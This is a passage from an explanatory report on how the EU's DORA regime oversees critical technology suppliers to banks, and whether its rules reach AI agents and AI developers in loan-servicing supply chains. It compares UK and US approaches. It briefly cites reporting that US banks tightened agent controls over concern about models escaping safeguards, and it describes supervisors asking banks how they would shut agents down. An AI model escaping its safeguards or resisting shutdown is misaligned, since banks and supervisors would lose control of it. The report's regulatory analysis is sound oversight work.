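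One measure covers the periods before and after DORA took effect. In an EBA survey that the European Supervisory Authorities cite, the share of banks that had suffered a major incident from a successful cyberattack fell from 35% in the previous round to 28% in autumn 2025. The fall is weak evidence that DORA helped, because DORA had applied for less than a year, banks had other reasons to spend money on security, and attackers may have been busier elsewhere.

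Inspection findings are even harder to interpret, because they depend on how hard the inspectors look. Suppose 90 out of 100 banks have a weakness in how they manage suppliers, in both of two years. In the first year, inspectors catch half of the weak banks and report 45. The supervisor then hires specialists who catch nine in ten, and it reports 81. The number rises only because the supervisor has become better at finding weaknesses. A change in supervision can also lower the count. The ECB issued fewer corrective measures in 2025 because it had chosen to concentrate on the most serious shortcomings, so the fall is weak evidence about whether banks improved.

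The 92% from 2026 could reflect poor security at nearly every large bank, or a supervisor with high standards and a long checklist. Both are probably partly true. The ECB (2026) announced the results together with supervisory priorities that focus on banks' financial and operational resilience, so it evidently takes the deficiencies seriously.

The enforcement cases have a different weakness. Regulators investigated these banks because something had gone badly wrong, so the notices can't show how risky it is to accept a supplier's word without testing it. If 50 banks did this and two had a disaster, regulators would publish two notices blaming the lack of testing, and nobody would publish anything about the other 48. Both banks in the actual cases also settled, so no tribunal tested the regulators' account of events.

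However, a notice is better evidence of how a failure came about than any statistic in this section, because the investigators could demand contracts, board papers and emails and see who had known what and when. If a bank did not ask how its card processor would cope with an outage, and then had no answer for its customers when one happened, the connection is clear without a control group.

Better evidence may come from the ESAs, which intend to analyse incident reports together with the registers of information, despite the registers' faults. They could then group 40 reports of the same breakdown under one supplier, and see how many incidents start at the suppliers that the most banks rely on. They might also compare banks that renegotiated their contracts early with banks that did so late, but any difference might not be due to the contracts, because the early banks are probably better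 run in other ways.

The current evidence can still help a firm decide what to check. Asking a supplier for test results costs little, and the two British cases show how expensive not asking can be. But legislators can't use the records to find out how many outages DORA has prevented.

### The failures that recur

The best-documented problem is banks accepting a supplier's assurance without testing it. TSB accepted an assurance that its platform was ready, and Raphaels never established what its processor would do in an outage. In an agent chain, the bank would make the same mistake if a credit-data company said its agent could tell borrowers apart and the bank never tested the agent on two people with the same name.

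TSB knew that Sabis used subcontractors, but did not make sure Sabis could manage so many. Gaps in the trial registers suggest that other banks have trouble even naming their suppliers' subcontractors. An AI agent that chooses its own helpers could make both problems worse, because it might bring in a company that neither the bank nor the servicing company has assessed.

Synapse is the clearest example of records that disagree. The case was dramatic, but the underlying fault is ordinary, because two companies each keep a record and nobody compares them until there is a dispute. With the loan agent, the servicing company's log could show a payment pause that is missing from the bank's loan record. The borrower would then believe she may skip a payment that the bank later tries to collect.

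There is less evidence on late notice. The ESAs plan to help supervisors chase overdue incident reports, and the 15% of incidents without a final report suggest that some firms are slow to finish them. But those reports go from banks to supervisors, and there seem to be no public figures on how long suppliers take to tell banks, although every deadline in DORA's reporting system depends on it. With agents, the delay could begin when an AI developer releases a new version of its model and end only when enough borrowers have complained for the bank to ask what changed.

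## Who supervises the suppliers that everyone depends on?

A new version of the AI developer's model could mislead borrowers at many banks at once. Suppose 60 banks use services that run on the model, each service answers 5,000 queries a day, and for one query in 1,000 the new version gives a wrong answer where the old one gave a right one. Each bank gives five new wrong answers a day, few enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. The 60 banks together give 300 a day, but no single bank can see the total.

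A bank can manage its own contracts well and still miss the danger created when many banks depend on the same supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) therefore has the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) directly oversee the most widely shared suppliers.

### Why good control at each bank isn't enough

Suppose each of the 60 banks has a supplier that fails on one day in 500. If the banks all use different suppliers and the failures are unrelated, the chance that five or more banks lose the service on any given day is less than one in a million. If they all use the same supplier, all 60 lose the service together about once every 500 days. Each bank has outages equally often in both cases, so it can't tell from its own records whether the other banks share its supplier.

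Someone whose bank is down can often pay with another bank's card, but not if the outage is at a company that both banks rent their computers from. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that EU regulators worry about an outage at a technology company that many banks use.

Shared dependence on one supplier can also weaken a bank's own precautions. Suppose the bank in the loan example asks the servicing company to send every debt summary to a checking company, whose agent searches the records again and flags any summary that seems to describe the wrong person. The checking company and the credit-data company have different owners and sell different products, but their agents run on the same developer's model.

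Suppose each agent picks the wrong person in 2% of cases where two people share a name. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 4 of every 10,000 such cases. But if the shared model leads the second agent to repeat half of the first one's mistakes, both would be wrong in 100 of every 10,000. The second agent would then catch only half of the first one's errors, while the bank thinks it catches 98%. An outage at the developer would also stop both agents at once.

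The bank could find this link in its own register if the developer's name appeared below both companies, but it still wouldn't know how many other banks depended on the same model. In a speech on 30 September 2026, ECB president Christine Lagarde said that AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions (*Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI.

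### How a supplier becomes a critical provider

The ESAs draw up the list of critical providers every year. Their guide, the European Supervisory Authorities' *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA): Oversight of critical third-party providers* (2025), describes the procedure:

1. The ESAs pool the registers of information, which they receive through national supervisors.
2. The ESAs apply six numerical criteria to the pooled data, and then five qualitative ones to the suppliers that remain. The criteria cover how much a large failure would disrupt finance, how important the supplier's customers are, how far their critical functions rely on it, and how hard it would be to replace.
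3. The Lead Overseer tells each supplier the result, and the supplier has six weeks to respond with a reasoned statement.
4. The ESAs make the final decision together and publish the list.

DORA counts reliance through subcontractors as well as through direct contracts. Suppose that 15 of 300 banks buy access to the AI developer's model directly and another 120 use it through companies such as the credit-data company. In total, 45% of the banks rely on the developer, though only 5% have direct contracts with it. If a third of the 120 leave the developer out of their registers, the ESAs would see a figure of about 32% in the registers. Gaps in the registers can therefore make a supplier look less important than it is, although the ESAs may use other information too.

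The Lead Overseer is the ESA responsible for the largest share of the assets held by the supplier's financial customers. If a cloud company's customers were banks with €600 billion in assets, insurers with €300 billion and investment funds with €100 billion, the European Banking Authority (EBA) would take the role. The choice matters less than it might because the three ESAs do the work through one joint team. Marc Andries has led the team since October 2024, according to the EBA's *ESAs appoint Director to lead their DORA joint oversight* (2024).

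Some suppliers can't become critical providers: companies that serve only their own corporate group, financial firms that sell technology to other financial firms, and suppliers that work only in one member state for firms active there. The last exclusion would apply to the servicing company in the loan example if all its customers were in its own country, even if every bank there used it.

A supplier that the ESAs leave off the list can ask to join it. According to EIOPA's website, the supplier pays a fixed fee of €50,000 and should get an answer within six months of its formal application.

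### What a Lead Overseer can do

Each critical provider gets its own examination team, with staff from the ESAs and from the authorities that supervise its customers. The team assesses the provider's risks every year and uses that assessment to plan its work. The providers pay fees that cover the full cost of the oversight.

| Power | What it involves | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request for information | Answering is voluntary, but the answer must not mislead | No penalty |
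| Request by decision | A formal demand with a deadline | Periodic penalty payments |
| General investigation | Examining records, and questioning the provider's representatives | Periodic penalty payments |
| Inspection | Entering premises, examining systems and data, and sealing rooms or records | Periodic penalty payments; supervisors may also make banks end their contracts |
| Recommendation | Proposing a remedy for a weakness the team has found | Public naming, warnings to banks and, as a last resort, an order that banks suspend or end the service |

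Under Article 35 of DORA, a periodic penalty payment is a daily charge of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, which continues until the provider complies or six months have passed. A provider with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion could be charged up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months, which is roughly 0.5% of a year's turnover. A company of that size could afford the charge, but it would have little reason to pay it just to withhold a document.

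The charge applies when a provider withholds information, obstructs an examination or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. A provider that openly declines to follow a recommendation does not face the charge, because recommendations aren't binding.

A Lead Overseer's recommendations can cover matters such as security updates, the terms on which the provider serves financial firms, and its plans to subcontract, including whether it should enter into a particular subcontract at all. The Lead Overseer issues them within three months of completing an investigation or inspection, and the provider then has 30 days to show how they would affect its customers outside finance. Simple fixes might then take three to six months and complex ones up to two years.

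### When a provider says no

Under Article 42 of DORA, a critical provider has 60 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation. If it will, the Lead Overseer asks for a plan and checks progress against it. If it won't, it must explain why. The Lead Overseer may accept the explanation, for example if the provider has found a better way to fix the problem. If the explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer must publish the provider's name and the nature of its non-compliance.

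After that, most of the pressure falls on the provider's customers. Suppose the Lead Overseer tells a cloud company to separate two data centres that share a power supply, and the company refuses. The bank's supervisor could ask the bank how it would cope if both data centres failed. The bank might have to pay for a backup with another company, although it had no part in the refusal.

### The first nineteen

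The ESAs published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes them as supplying services that range from core infrastructure to business and data services. The nineteen providers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but also companies that few bank customers would think of as part of the financial system, such as the data-centre operator Equinix and the telephone company Orange.

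The list leaves out Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. On the day the ESAs published the list, a Cloudflare outage disrupted services around the world. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* noted that some suppliers left out could arguably meet the criteria. It suggested that the ESAs might examine such companies indirectly, by looking at how the designated providers manage their subcontractors. That would work only for companies that supply a designated provider, not for others in a bank's supply chain.

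There is little to report about results. The ESAs spent 2025 completing DORA's detailed rules, setting up the bodies that coordinate oversight and developing their methods, according to GRC Report's *EU Supervisors Spotlight Digital Risk & Cyber Resilience as Financial System Evolves*. There seem to be no published cases of a provider refusing a recommendation or paying a penalty. Recommendations are confidential, so the lack of published cases could mean that providers are cooperating, that the work is at an early stage, or both. Banks learn only about the risks associated with the Lead Overseer's recommendations, although their supervisors learn what was recommended.

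### Britain's four and America's older power

In the UK's version of this system, the Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them. The first four designations, of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. They apply to named legal entities, such as Google Cloud EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK, and only to the systemic services those entities sell to the financial sector, according to *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

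The Treasury justified the choice by noting that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on the same four companies for their infrastructure. The figure covers organisations in general, so it doesn't measure how heavily banks depend on any one of the four. But with so many organisations relying on the same few companies, one outage could plausibly affect many firms at once.

British regulators can make rules that bind a critical third party and direct it to act, whereas the ESAs, as Lead Overseers, can only make recommendations. The EU oversees a wider range of companies, with nineteen providers that include consultancies and telephone networks as well as cloud companies.

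All four of the UK's critical third parties belong to groups that are also on the EU list. Without coordination, British and EU authorities could each inspect a cloud company for the same weakness and ask for incompatible repairs. In January 2026 the ESAs signed a memorandum of understanding with the three British authorities on overseeing such companies. The ESAs first had to check that the British authorities would protect confidential information as strictly as EU law requires, and EIOPA lists their secrecy rules as equivalent.

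American regulators have had a simpler power for much longer. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets a bank's federal regulator examine work that the bank outsources, such as bookkeeping or preparing account statements, as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The regulator doesn't have to designate the supplier as critical first, so it could examine a small loan-servicing company with three bank customers, which the EU and UK systems are unlikely to reach. But banks have far more suppliers than regulators have examiners, so regulators still have to choose which suppliers to examine.

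### Can the EU oversee an American parent company?

Many of the critical providers belong to groups based outside the EU. The list names EU subsidiaries for some of them, but regulators could still have limited control over the cloud providers, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). An inspector who visits a subsidiary's office in Dublin or Luxembourg may find that the engineers who could change the system work in Seattle.

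According to their guide, the ESAs designate whole groups where applicable, so they can oversee every subsidiary that provides the relevant services. Under DORA, banks may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. For providers on the first list, that period ended on 18 November 2026. The ESAs can also inspect sites outside the EU, but only if the provider consents and the foreign authority doesn't object.

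These provisions give the ESAs someone to question and somewhere to send a formal demand, but they don't let the ESAs force an American parent company to redesign its systems. The company's wish to keep its European bank customers probably gives the ESAs more influence than any of these legal powers.

### Do non-binding recommendations matter?

A provider might ignore a recommendation if following it would cost more than the bad publicity. According to the guide, public naming encourages providers to take recommendations seriously. That is probably true of a company that earns most of its money from banks, since each bank would have to explain to its supervisor why it was staying with the provider. It is less certain for a company that earns 3% of its revenue from finance.

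The last resort, ordering banks to stop using a supplier, is hardest to use against the suppliers that banks depend on most. If hundreds of banks had to leave the same cloud company, the move could cause the disruption that oversight is meant to prevent, and both the company and the ESAs know this. Supervisors could more believably threaten to make banks suspend only one faulty service or move one function at a time.

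The British approach avoids part of this problem because regulators can direct the supplier itself. It is too new to show whether large technology companies follow directions more readily than recommendations. For now, the EU system depends heavily on cooperation, and it may be most useful for the information it gives supervisors about companies they could not previously inspect.

### Is designation a seal of approval?

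Some banks may treat a place on the list as proof that a supplier is safe. Morgan Lewis called designation a possible "double-edged sword" for banks. Direct oversight gives them some assurance, but the provider may use it to argue that customers need fewer controls of their own. If a bank wants to send auditors, for example, a cloud company could reply that the ESAs have already inspected it.

According to PwC Legal, designating a supplier as critical does not change the bank's own duties. The law firm TLT advised firms to work harder to get the required terms into their contracts, including service levels, continuity obligations and termination rights. British rules also forbid critical third parties from suggesting that designation means the regulators endorse them.

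A company gets onto the list of designated suppliers because its failure would do a lot of damage, so a badly run company could qualify as easily as a good one. If banks took the list as a recommendation and moved their work to the companies on it, the sector would depend even more on the same few suppliers.

### Where AI developers stand

Specialist AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the EU list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Andries said AI companies had shown interest in coming under the framework, but the authorities set no timetable and announced no designation. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) similarly reported that DORA could "eventually"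 reach these companies.

Google and Microsoft also sell AI models through cloud services, and both are already critical providers. If a bank uses Google's model through Google Cloud, the ESAs can probably examine that service, but they have no direct power over a specialist developer that sells the bank a similar model directly.

An AI company might want to apply for official oversight. If it has hundreds of bank customers, it might prefer one team of official inspectors to hundreds of separate audit requests, even though the banks would keep their audit rights. Oversight could also reassure cautious customers, and the €50,000 application fee would be trivial for a large developer. There seems to be no public record of an AI company applying.

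If the ESAs assess developers through the ordinary procedure, the data may lag behind the developers' growth. The first list appeared in November 2025 and relied on registers from the previous spring. At the same pace, a bank that began using a developer's model in January 2026 would report it in a register dated 31 December 2026, and the ESAs would use that register for a list in about November 2027, 22 months after the bank started. The ESAs could act sooner because they have other sources, and they already know that the subject is urgent. *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they called for stronger governance and more consistent supervision to deal with cyber risks from advanced AI models.

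In the loan example, designating the AI developer could solve a problem for the bank that contracts can't. The developer can turn away the bank's inspectors, but it would have to admit the Lead Overseer's team or risk the daily charge. The team could ask how the developer tests new versions of its model and how much notice it gives customers. If the team recommended 40 days' notice instead of 14 and the developer agreed, every bank further up the chain would have more time to react.

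The ESAs' guide says that oversight doesn't cover issues with services that a critical provider sells to customers outside DORA, and the credit-data company may well be such a customer. The developer could therefore argue that the overseer has no say over the terms it offers that company, even though a bank depends on the result. The ESAs could reply that indirect reliance counts under DORA in deciding which providers are critical, and that a fault in the model harms borrowers regardless of who signed the contract. The ESAs may have to settle this before oversight of AI developers can do much for banks that use models through other companies.

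The servicing company and the credit-data company would probably remain too small to qualify for EU oversight, so no EU overseer would examine the agents they run. Even if a Lead Overseer found the developer's model well tested and its security excellent, the credit-data company's agent could still search for borrowers by name without checking their dates of birth.

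## Do the financial rules already cover AI agents?

The rules mostly cover AI agents used by banks and other financial entities in the EU. DORA doesn't define an AI agent, but its definition of an ICT service is broad enough to cover almost any agent that another company supplies under a lasting contract. In the loan example, the bank therefore has duties concerning the credit-data company's agent, even if no EU overseer examines that agent. It is less clear whether the law covers an agent that the bank's software finds online and uses once without a contract. If a regulated financial firm runs the agent as part of a financial service, the bank generally follows the EBA's guidelines instead of DORA's rules on suppliers.

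### What makes something an ICT service?

Article 3 of DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), defines ICT services as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" to one or more users "on an ongoing basis". The users can be inside or outside the bank, such as employees or borrowers. The definition doesn't depend on how the software works, so a fixed database query and an agent that devises its own steps are both digital services. According to the recitals, the legislators wanted a broad reading so that the act could keep pace with technology.

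Each bank has to classify its own services, as the European Commission confirmed in *DORA030*, an official question and answer on the website of the insurance authority EIOPA.

The words "on an ongoing basis" are harder to apply, because DORA doesn't explain them. Somebody asked for criteria in October 2024, but ESMA's *ICT Service definition* (2024) lists the question as rejected and gives no reason. A bank could take the phrase to mean that the contract lasts for some time, that the bank uses the service repeatedly, or that the supplier keeps the service running for anyone who calls it. The choice of meaning makes no difference for most purchases, but it can determine whether the supplier rules apply to an agent that a bank calls only once.

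| How the bank gets the agent or model | Is it an ICT service under DORA? | How clear is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank subscribes to an agent | Yes | Clear |
| A supplier's product uses a developer's model | The product is, and a developer that runs the model for the supplier is a subcontractor | Clear, but arguable if the supplier downloaded the model |
| The bank's software finds an agent and calls it once, without a contract | Probably not, if it really is a single call | Arguable |
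| A regulated financial firm runs the agent | Not if the agent is part of a regulated service; yes if it is unrelated to one | Clear at the extremes, arguable for add-ons |

### Subscriptions and built-in models

A bank that pays €3,000 a month for an agent to read loan applications is buying an ICT service on any reading of DORA's definition. Paying per task wouldn't change that, as long as the bank could use the agent whenever it needed to. DORA also applies to agents that do trivial work, though the bank has fewer duties when the work is less important.

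Banks also use AI models that are built into other products. A supplier's customer-service program might send each question to an AI developer's computers and display the answer under the supplier's brand. The program is an ICT service and the developer is a subcontractor, so the developer's failures are part of the third-party risk that Article 3 defines. The bank therefore has to consider which model its supplier chooses.

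The position is less clear if the supplier downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, and runs it on its own computers. The developer then provides no ongoing service and may not know that the supplier exists. The model is more like any other software in the product. The supplier must answer to the bank for how the model behaves, but there may be no subcontractor to give notice of changes or accept an audit.

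### An agent called once

Suppose a borrower sends the bank a court document in Lithuanian. The bank's agent finds a free translation agent in an online directory, sends it the document, and never uses that agent again. The translation company's posted terms might legally count as a contract, but nobody at the bank has negotiated with the company.

There is a good argument that this isn't an ICT service, because one call is hardly "ongoing". Other parts of DORA also assume a contract. The register of information lists contractual arrangements, and the definition of a non-EU supplier requires a contract with a financial entity. But the general definition of an ICT supplier doesn't mention a contract, and the translation agent may run day and night for anyone who calls it.

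Both readings have awkward results. If the translation call falls outside the definition, DORA's supplier rules don't apply to it, even though a stranger's computer now holds a borrower's court document. If it falls inside, the call itself puts the bank in breach, because the bank has used an ICT service without the contract terms that DORA requires. For a single call, the first reading fits the definition's wording better.

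That reading becomes much less convincing when a bank makes many such calls. A bank whose agents call 1,000 different outside agents a day, each only once, clearly depends on outside agents every day, although it has no lasting relationship with any of them. A supervisor could reasonably treat the directory as the ongoing service, since the bank relies on it for every call. But the directory's operator may know nothing about how the listed agents work.

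If the translation agent published the document, the bank would still be responsible for the leak. DORA's general duties cover any reasonably identifiable risk from using computer systems, whether or not a supplier is involved.

The case for applying the supplier rules is stronger if the servicing company's agent calls the translation agent, because the bank receives a continuing service from that company and the translation agent performs part of it, even if only for four seconds. The bank's contract can also forbid the servicing company from using helpers that the bank hasn't approved.

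### An agent run by a regulated financial firm

The Commission dealt with services between financial firms on 22 January 2025, five days after DORA began to apply. Under its answer, a bank that receives a digital service connected to another firm's financial services checks two things:

1. Does the service meet the definition of an ICT service?
2. Are the firm and its financial service regulated under EU law, or under the law of a member state or another country?

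If the answer to both is yes, the bank treats the service as predominantly financial and doesn't apply the rules on ICT suppliers. A payment company's agent that chooses a route for each transfer and sends the money would probably count as a financial service. If the same company sold the bank an agent that wrote job advertisements, that would be an ICT service, because it has nothing to do with payments.

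An agent that checks transfers for fraud is harder to classify. The Commission's reasoning also covers extra services that are inseparable from a regulated service, or preparatory or necessary to it, as long as the firm doesn't provide them on their own. The fraud agent would therefore be treated like the payment service if it were sold only as part of that service. If the bank could buy it separately, it would probably be an ICT service, even if the software were identical.

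This exemption removes only the rules on ICT suppliers. The bank's other duties under DORA remain, so it would still have to report a major incident caused by the payment company's agent.

It isn't entirely clear who can use the exemption. A question submitted in March 2025 asked whether the Commission meant only the firms on DORA's own list of financial entities, and whether regulation in another country was enough if that country's rules were weaker than DORA. EIOPA's *3308* records that the question was rejected because DORA030 had already answered it. But DORA030 doesn't settle whether a regulated firm that isn't on the list can use the exemption.

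That uncertainty could affect the loan example. If the servicing company held a national loan-servicing licence, it might argue that its agent was part of a regulated financial service, although loan-servicing companies aren't on DORA's list. The credit-data company would have a weaker argument. The list includes credit rating agencies, but those rate companies and bonds and don't keep files on ordinary borrowers.

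A bank that relies on the exemption also takes some legal risk. The ESAs took a similar position for the 2024 trial of the registers but withdrew it that July, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission clarifies definition of ‘ICT services’ under DORA* (2025). The law firm considers the Commission's answer helpful but, in principle, not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

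### When the EBA's guidelines apply instead

A service that isn't an ICT service may come under the EBA's new guidelines on third-party risk (EBA/GL/2026/09). According to Linklaters, the 2025 draft gave administrative services, customer services and regulated financial services as examples. The payment company's transfer agent would fit under regulated financial services. Until the new guidelines take effect, the bank has to check whether the arrangement counts as outsourcing under the 2019 guidelines.

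Mixed services are the main difficulty. PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements* called the draft's split between ICT and other services practically unmanageable, because modern services usually combine the two. It noted that even the EBA's examples of non-ICT services were nearly all hybrids. Other respondents to the consultation also wanted a clearer definition, according to DLA Piper (2026). The EBA's final version makes a clear formal distinction, but firms still have to classify mixed services themselves, as Morrison Foerster noted.

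To classify the service, a bank could start by asking what would happen if the supplier switched off the agent. If the servicing company's employees could keep answering borrowers, only more slowly, the bank would be buying a customer service that uses software. If borrowers got no answers at all, it would be buying an ICT service. This isn't a legal test, and the result could change as the company replaced its staff with agents, so the bank would need to review the classification even if the contract stayed the same.

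The choice has a limited effect on a bank's daily work because the guidelines follow DORA's pattern, but it matters more for supervisors. If 60 banks hire the same servicing company and half of them treat it as a non-ICT supplier, the ESAs could miss some of its customers when they pool the registers of ICT contracts. The guidelines reduce this risk by asking firms to keep an up-to-date register that covers both kinds of arrangement.

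### What supervisors ask about agents

Supervisors have started to act before lawyers have settled these definitions. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, an October article for Reuters, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

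US regulators are asking banks what limits they put on their AI agents, whether people still make the key decisions, and how they would shut the systems down, according to a summary of the Reuters report by Constantin (2026), *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*. According to the same summary, banks in the euro area must map where they use AI, including through outside suppliers, so that they can switch systems off and restart them safely.

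These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the three US agencies declined to comment. The supervisors' questions aren't new rules, but a bank that can't answer them has a good reason to improve its controls. In November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that some US banks were tightening controls on their own agents.

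For the loan service, a useful map would show the servicing company's agent, the credit-data company's agent behind it, and what stops working if either is off. The bank can't draw this map from its register of information, because the register doesn't show where agents do the work. The bank would have to ask the servicing company, which would have to ask the credit-data company.

### The ECB's letter is about cyberattacks

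These questions are easy to confuse with a letter that the ECB sent to the heads of large banks on 7 July, which also deals with AI and suppliers. In that letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, was mainly concerned that attackers could use AI models to find and exploit software weaknesses before banks repaired them. She doesn't ask banks what limits they put on agents that work for them.

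Buch gave the banks until 31 October to submit action plans. In the short term, they were to repair weaknesses faster, get better at detecting attacks, and check that their control of suppliers was good enough. A bank often can't repair a supplier's software itself, so an annex to the letter suggests that banks find out how prepared their suppliers are for faster repairs and reflect the need for speed in their contracts.

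The ECB moved its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to give banks time for this work. By 9 November it was assessing the plans and intended to share good practices with the industry, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026).

The letter sets out what the supervisor expects, but the underlying legal duties come from DORA, which Buch described as "highly relevant and valid". The ESAs took a similar approach in July, working with national authorities to clarify what they expected of firms under the existing rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

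### Guidance outside the EU

Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026) reported that regulators were pressing banks on access to data, internal controls and the risks from outside vendors. The Standard's version of the story, under the same title, mentions a request for information that extends to agentic systems. Such a request lets the agencies collect views before they decide whether to act, and it imposes no duties.

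British supervisors would rather work with banks than set new rules, two sources told Reuters. They want the largest banks to review backup systems that are completely separate from their main ones. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had criticised the UK authorities for waiting to see what AI would do to finance. It wanted the Financial Conduct Authority to explain how existing rules on consumer protection and managers' accountability apply to AI, though MPs can't force the regulator to do so.

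Singapore has gone further towards setting expectations specifically for AI. In November 2025, its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk that would cover AI agents as well as older kinds of model. Breaking its guidelines isn't an offence, but the regulator can consider how well a firm follows them when judging how risky the firm is.

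The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities but whose decisions aren't binding, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) in October. The FSB found that authorities were still at an early stage in tracking AI risks and lacked important data, according to The Star's *AI’s growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025). It was also concerned that too many firms might rely on the same models and specialised hardware, with few alternatives, according to CGTN's *Global financial watchdogs to ramp up monitoring of AI* (2025).

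The most detailed treatment of agents is *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), by Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, and the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative. It is neither guidance nor policy, which makes it one of the least binding documents. The paper warns that using varied direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same models or identity services. It also recommends controlling the outcome of an agent's work as well as the actions it may take. For example, an agent allowed to change repayment dates could stay within its permissions and still give 200 borrowers the wrong date.

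### Do agents need rules of their own?

Those who think the existing rules are enough can point out that DORA regulates a bank's dependence on other companies, whatever technology those companies use. A borrower who wrongly loses payment relief suffers the same harm whether a clerk or an AI agent made the mistake, and the bank is responsible in both cases. According to The Daily Record (2026), US agencies have so far taken a similar view, using existing frameworks instead of writing rules specifically for AI.

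Special rules for AI agents would also need to define an agent, and suppliers could design their products to fall outside the definition. If the rules covered only software that acts without human approval, a supplier could hire someone to approve 400 decisions an hour. That person would have nine seconds for each decision, which is hardly enough time to read a borrower's file.

Legislation is slow, too. DORA began to apply five years and nine months after the ESAs first asked for it. At that pace, a law on agents requested in December 2026 would apply from about September 2032. Guidelines are quicker. The EBA took 14 months to turn its draft on third-party risk into a final text, although firms don't have to follow it yet.

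The argument for specific rules is that general ones leave some problems open. General rules don't address an agent that gains new powers without any change of subcontractor, and they don't include a right to suspend a service. Also, if each bank decides for itself what "ongoing" means, two banks can use the same agent in the same way and follow different rules.

Some agents don't fit the supplier rules, because the bank's customers choose them. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions in them. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise. Registers and exit plans won't settle who repays a customer whose own agent sends money to the wrong person.

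A few specific additions to the existing rules are better justified than a separate body of law for agents. The rule that the bank stays responsible works for any technology, and there seems to be no published case of a supervisor being unable to act because an agent fell outside a definition, though few such cases may have arisen yet. The ECB's Christine Lagarde said in her September speech that most uses of AI in finance still involved limited autonomy, but that agents were beginning to gain more discretion in areas such as trading strategies, according to The Brussels Times.

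The Commission could clear up some of the uncertainty with another official answer, for example on whether 1,000 single calls to different agents amount to an ongoing service. But its answers can only clarify the law, so the EU would have to change the rules if it wanted to require every bank to be able to stop a supplier's agent within five minutes.

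## Where does the comparison with AI agents break down?

The legislators who wrote DORA could assume that a bank would know its suppliers before they started work, and that a failing service would usually stop or lose data. They could also assume that a service would behave much the same while its contract stayed the same, and that people would have weeks to consider a change. External AI agents can make all four assumptions false. Firms outside finance that rely on these agents have a further problem, because usually no supervisor checks whether they control them.

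### Helpers chosen during the task

A bank can't use its right to object to a new subcontractor if the servicing company's agent finds a translation agent in a directory and gets the translation back four seconds later.

The simplest answer for important work is the approved list described earlier, but it can cause delays. If no company on the list can translate Lithuanian, the agent has to pass the document to an employee, and the borrower waits until the next day. For payment relief, that delay seems acceptable in return for knowing who has her papers.

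*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a more ambitious proposal from Google DeepMind researchers, describes markets in which agents advertise tasks, check bidders' digital certificates and agree on terms before work starts. At certain points in a delegation chain, called liability firebreaks, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything its helpers do or stop and ask a person for new authority.

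A bank supervisor would recognise this approach to monitoring, in which each agent checks its own helper and sends a signed report up the chain. The first company therefore checks whether the second is able to watch the third, rather than watching the third directly.

Tomašev and colleagues didn't test the framework. An obvious weakness is that a company's promise to accept liability is worth only as much as the company can pay. If a two-person translation company leaks 10,000 loan files, the bank will probably recover very little.

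Firms could also deal with unfamiliar agents the way shops deal with cards from unfamiliar banks. A shop accepts such a card because the card network decides which banks can join, enforces common rules and can expel members. A directory of agents could work similarly, and a firm relying on it would then assess one directory instead of thousands of agents. But the directory's operator would have to test the agents and cover some of the losses when they failed, not just list anyone who uploads a description.

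### Harm without an outage

An AI agent can stay available while making wrong decisions. The financial rules partly cover this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* (2024) requires a bank to count clients who were "adversely impacted" by an incident as well as those who couldn't use the service. A borrower whom the agent wrongly refuses could therefore count.

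It is harder to say whether the refusals are an incident at all. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems. An agent may confuse two borrowers while every system is secure, although a lawyer could argue that a wrong debt summary damages the integrity of the bank's data. The thresholds for a major incident are also high. One is 10% of the clients who use the service. An agent that misled 1% of borrowers would fall far short of that, so the incident would have to qualify on other grounds, such as lasting more than 24 hours and costing over €100,000.

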